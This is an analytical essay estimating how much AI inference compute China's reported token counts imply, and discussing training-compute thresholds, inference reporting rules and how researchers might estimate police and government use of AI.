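Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

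| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The 5 billion tokens people used each second include input. With eight input tokens for each output token, only about 560 million would be output, less than 3% of what these chips could generate. Yet chips were scarce in early 2026. Companies were using many of them for research or work that doesn't involve language, the most popular models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and companies need spare chips for busy hours. Token counts therefore account for only a small part of what the world's chips do.

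This may change, because Epoch AI finds that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and use about tenfold. It estimates that the world's software engineers alone could want up to 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used AI as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. With the longest inputs, that would be eight times the supply.

### From tokens to chips

A rough conversion of China's March figure into chips uses the same method as the earlier estimates for cameras and messages. Suppose the average model has 30 billion active parameters and the chips run at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate:

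- 140 trillion tokens × 2 × 30 billion FLOP = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day
- one H100 at 40% of peak ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day
- chips needed ≈ 120,000 H100e

China's total AI computing capacity was 2.45 million petaFLOP/s at the end of July 2026, according to National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). This equals about 2.5 million H100s if the government measures capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.2 million if it uses 8-bit. On these figures, processing the country's tokens would take 5% to 10% of its chips.

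The true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Change | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 120,000 |
| Average model with 5 billion active parameters | 20,000 |
| Average model with 100 billion active parameters | 410,000 |
| Speeds from the LMSYS test, one token in nine is output | 285,000 |
| Speeds from the LMSYS test, half of the tokens are output | 415,000 |
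| Enough chips for a busiest hour at three times the average | 370,000 |
| Agents' requests, with 80% of the input cached | 28,000 |
| Two companies report every token | 60,000 |
| 500 trillion tokens a day | 440,000 |

The starting case is probably too low if models generate much of the text. It assumes that input and output tokens are processed equally fast, but in the LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model, each H100 processed input more than twice as fast as it generated output. Much of China's inference also runs on weaker chips. At the speeds Ant Group got from its H20s, the case where one token in nine is output would take about 950,000 H20s. Because an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, these would add only about 140,000 H100e to a national total.

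Caching, by contrast, can make a token count overstate the computing, because an operator that stores an agent's KV cache doesn't have to process the same history again with each request. Suppose each request has 25,000 input tokens, of which 20,000 are already in the cache, and 1,000 output tokens. The chips then do the arithmetic for only 6,000 of the 26,000 tokens. If the official count includes the cached tokens, it overstates the computing by a factor of more than four.

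Agents may account for much of the growth in token use. A single instruction can set off several calls to a model, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). Yicai reports that the average input per request rose from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years. Yicai also cites Anthropic's finding that agents use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and groups of agents about 15 times as many. A thousandfold rise in tokens therefore doesn't mean AI completed a thousand times as many tasks.

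Double counting is possible because several companies can handle the same token. TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026) reports that Liu described a supply chain of firms that rent out chips, develop models and provide data or technical services. Phone companies also sell tokens, and China Telecom's cheapest plan offers 10 million a month for 9.9 yuan ($1.40). If a phone company and a developer both reported the tokens in that plan, the total would include them twice, though there is no direct evidence that this happens.

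Token counts leave out some of the inference most useful for control. Software that matches faces or number plates doesn't use tokens, and neither do most systems that rank videos. A police bureau that runs DeepSeek on its own servers does use tokens, but the model's developer can't see them and the bureau has little reason to report them.

### Training thresholds and inference reporting

Governments have written rules that require developers to report training but not inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed three sets of rules that use thresholds for training compute:

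- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.
- **United States.** An executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Britain.** A voluntary code in development uses similar but less strict benchmarks.

None of the three places any duty on inference. The model that Chinese police bureaus adopted in 2025 was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put it below both numerical thresholds. Even a developer whose model exceeded them would not have to disclose who its customers are or how much they use the model.

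Training compute thresholds may still identify dangerous models fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares test scores for models trained with different amounts of compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times more inference to reach the same score, although the main example, a test of hard science questions, implies a factor of only 14. More inference also stopped helping after a certain point, and models with more training scored higher at every level of inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful, and that Ord's worry that inference could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model equal to a 10²⁷ FLOP one is somewhat overstated.

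But this defence concerns only what a model can do. A training threshold would not register how many times a police force runs it.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor inference, verify it or enforce rules on it. One idea is to extend earlier proposals that would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious use. Ansari found that companies already sell technology that could support 15 of the 20 methods. These ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven methods they both rated.

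Inference is harder to monitor than training because training customers are few and rent thousands of chips for months, while inference customers send enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring individual requests also invades users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Rules for cloud companies don't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

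The main objection here is that none of the 20 methods works adequately against a capable state that runs the model itself. Companies can monitor customers on a government's behalf, but a security service with its own data centre can decline to report. Detailed logs could even help such a service, because they would record what each citizen asks an AI.

Reporting totals would avoid part of the privacy problem. A cloud company could publish the number of chip-hours or tokens it sold each quarter to police, other public bodies, businesses and individuals, without recording what anyone asked. These totals would show trends in countries where governments rent their computing and the law protects honest reporting, but they would reveal very little about Xinjiang.

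### The government's share

A national total is of limited use unless we know how much of it goes to police, censors and ministries. One percent of China's March figure is 1.4 trillion tokens a day, enough to read 1,000 tokens a day from every person in the country. The uncertainty in the total is far larger than one percent, so a mass-reading programme of that size could begin or end without visibly changing the official count.

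China's statisticians do not collect figures on how much computing power the police and local governments use. The 2025 survey forms require banks, national laboratories and large state companies to report their computing power, but provincial data offices have to report only whether public bodies in their area use AI in government work. Police departments report how many computer networks they have registered and how many data-security cases they have handled. Provincial governments must also report how much sensor data they store, including camera footage. That figure would put a limit on how much stored video their software could analyse, but the agency running the survey may publish only summaries.

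China's total should include the computing that its internet companies use for censorship, even though the government neither owns nor rents it. Four kinds of records could help researchers estimate the total.

Procurement records often describe the work in detail. The Zhangjiang tender, for example, gave the number of video feeds, enough to roughly estimate the chips needed. Adding up such tenders gives a partial estimate of planned inference, but some projects fail, and the most secret ones may never appear in public records.

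**Government cloud contracts.** A researcher can convert a contract's price into a number of chips, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's cloud bill. At $2.35 per chip-hour, $100 million a year pays for about 4,900 H100s, which could process 2.7 trillion input tokens a day at the speeds in the LMSYS test. But a cloud contract usually also covers storage, ordinary processors and support. If only a tenth of the money goes to AI chips, the estimate falls to 490 chips. Knowing the suppliers, as with the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026, does not help much unless the researcher also knows how much computing each one provides.

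**Lists of AI uses.** An entry in the lists that American agencies have disclosed could be a chatbot for 50 employees or a system that reads millions of applications a year. The lists would be far more useful if agencies added the number of cases or tokens that each system processes. This would take little extra work because their suppliers usually charge by use.

Total spending on police computing can provide an upper limit on how much inference the police run, but only if they don't use chips paid for from other budgets. Police can borrow computing from another ministry or order a company to provide it.

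Suppose a province has 50 million people, and tenders show that its police have bought 150 H100s. Reading 5,000 tokens a day from each person would take about 440 H100s at the speeds in the LMSYS test. If the police also have a computing budget of $40 million a year, they could rent at most 1,900. They might therefore have about a third of the chips they need to read everyone's messages, or about four times as many as they need. A disclosed figure for the tokens they process would narrow this range more than a better estimate of the whole country's chips.
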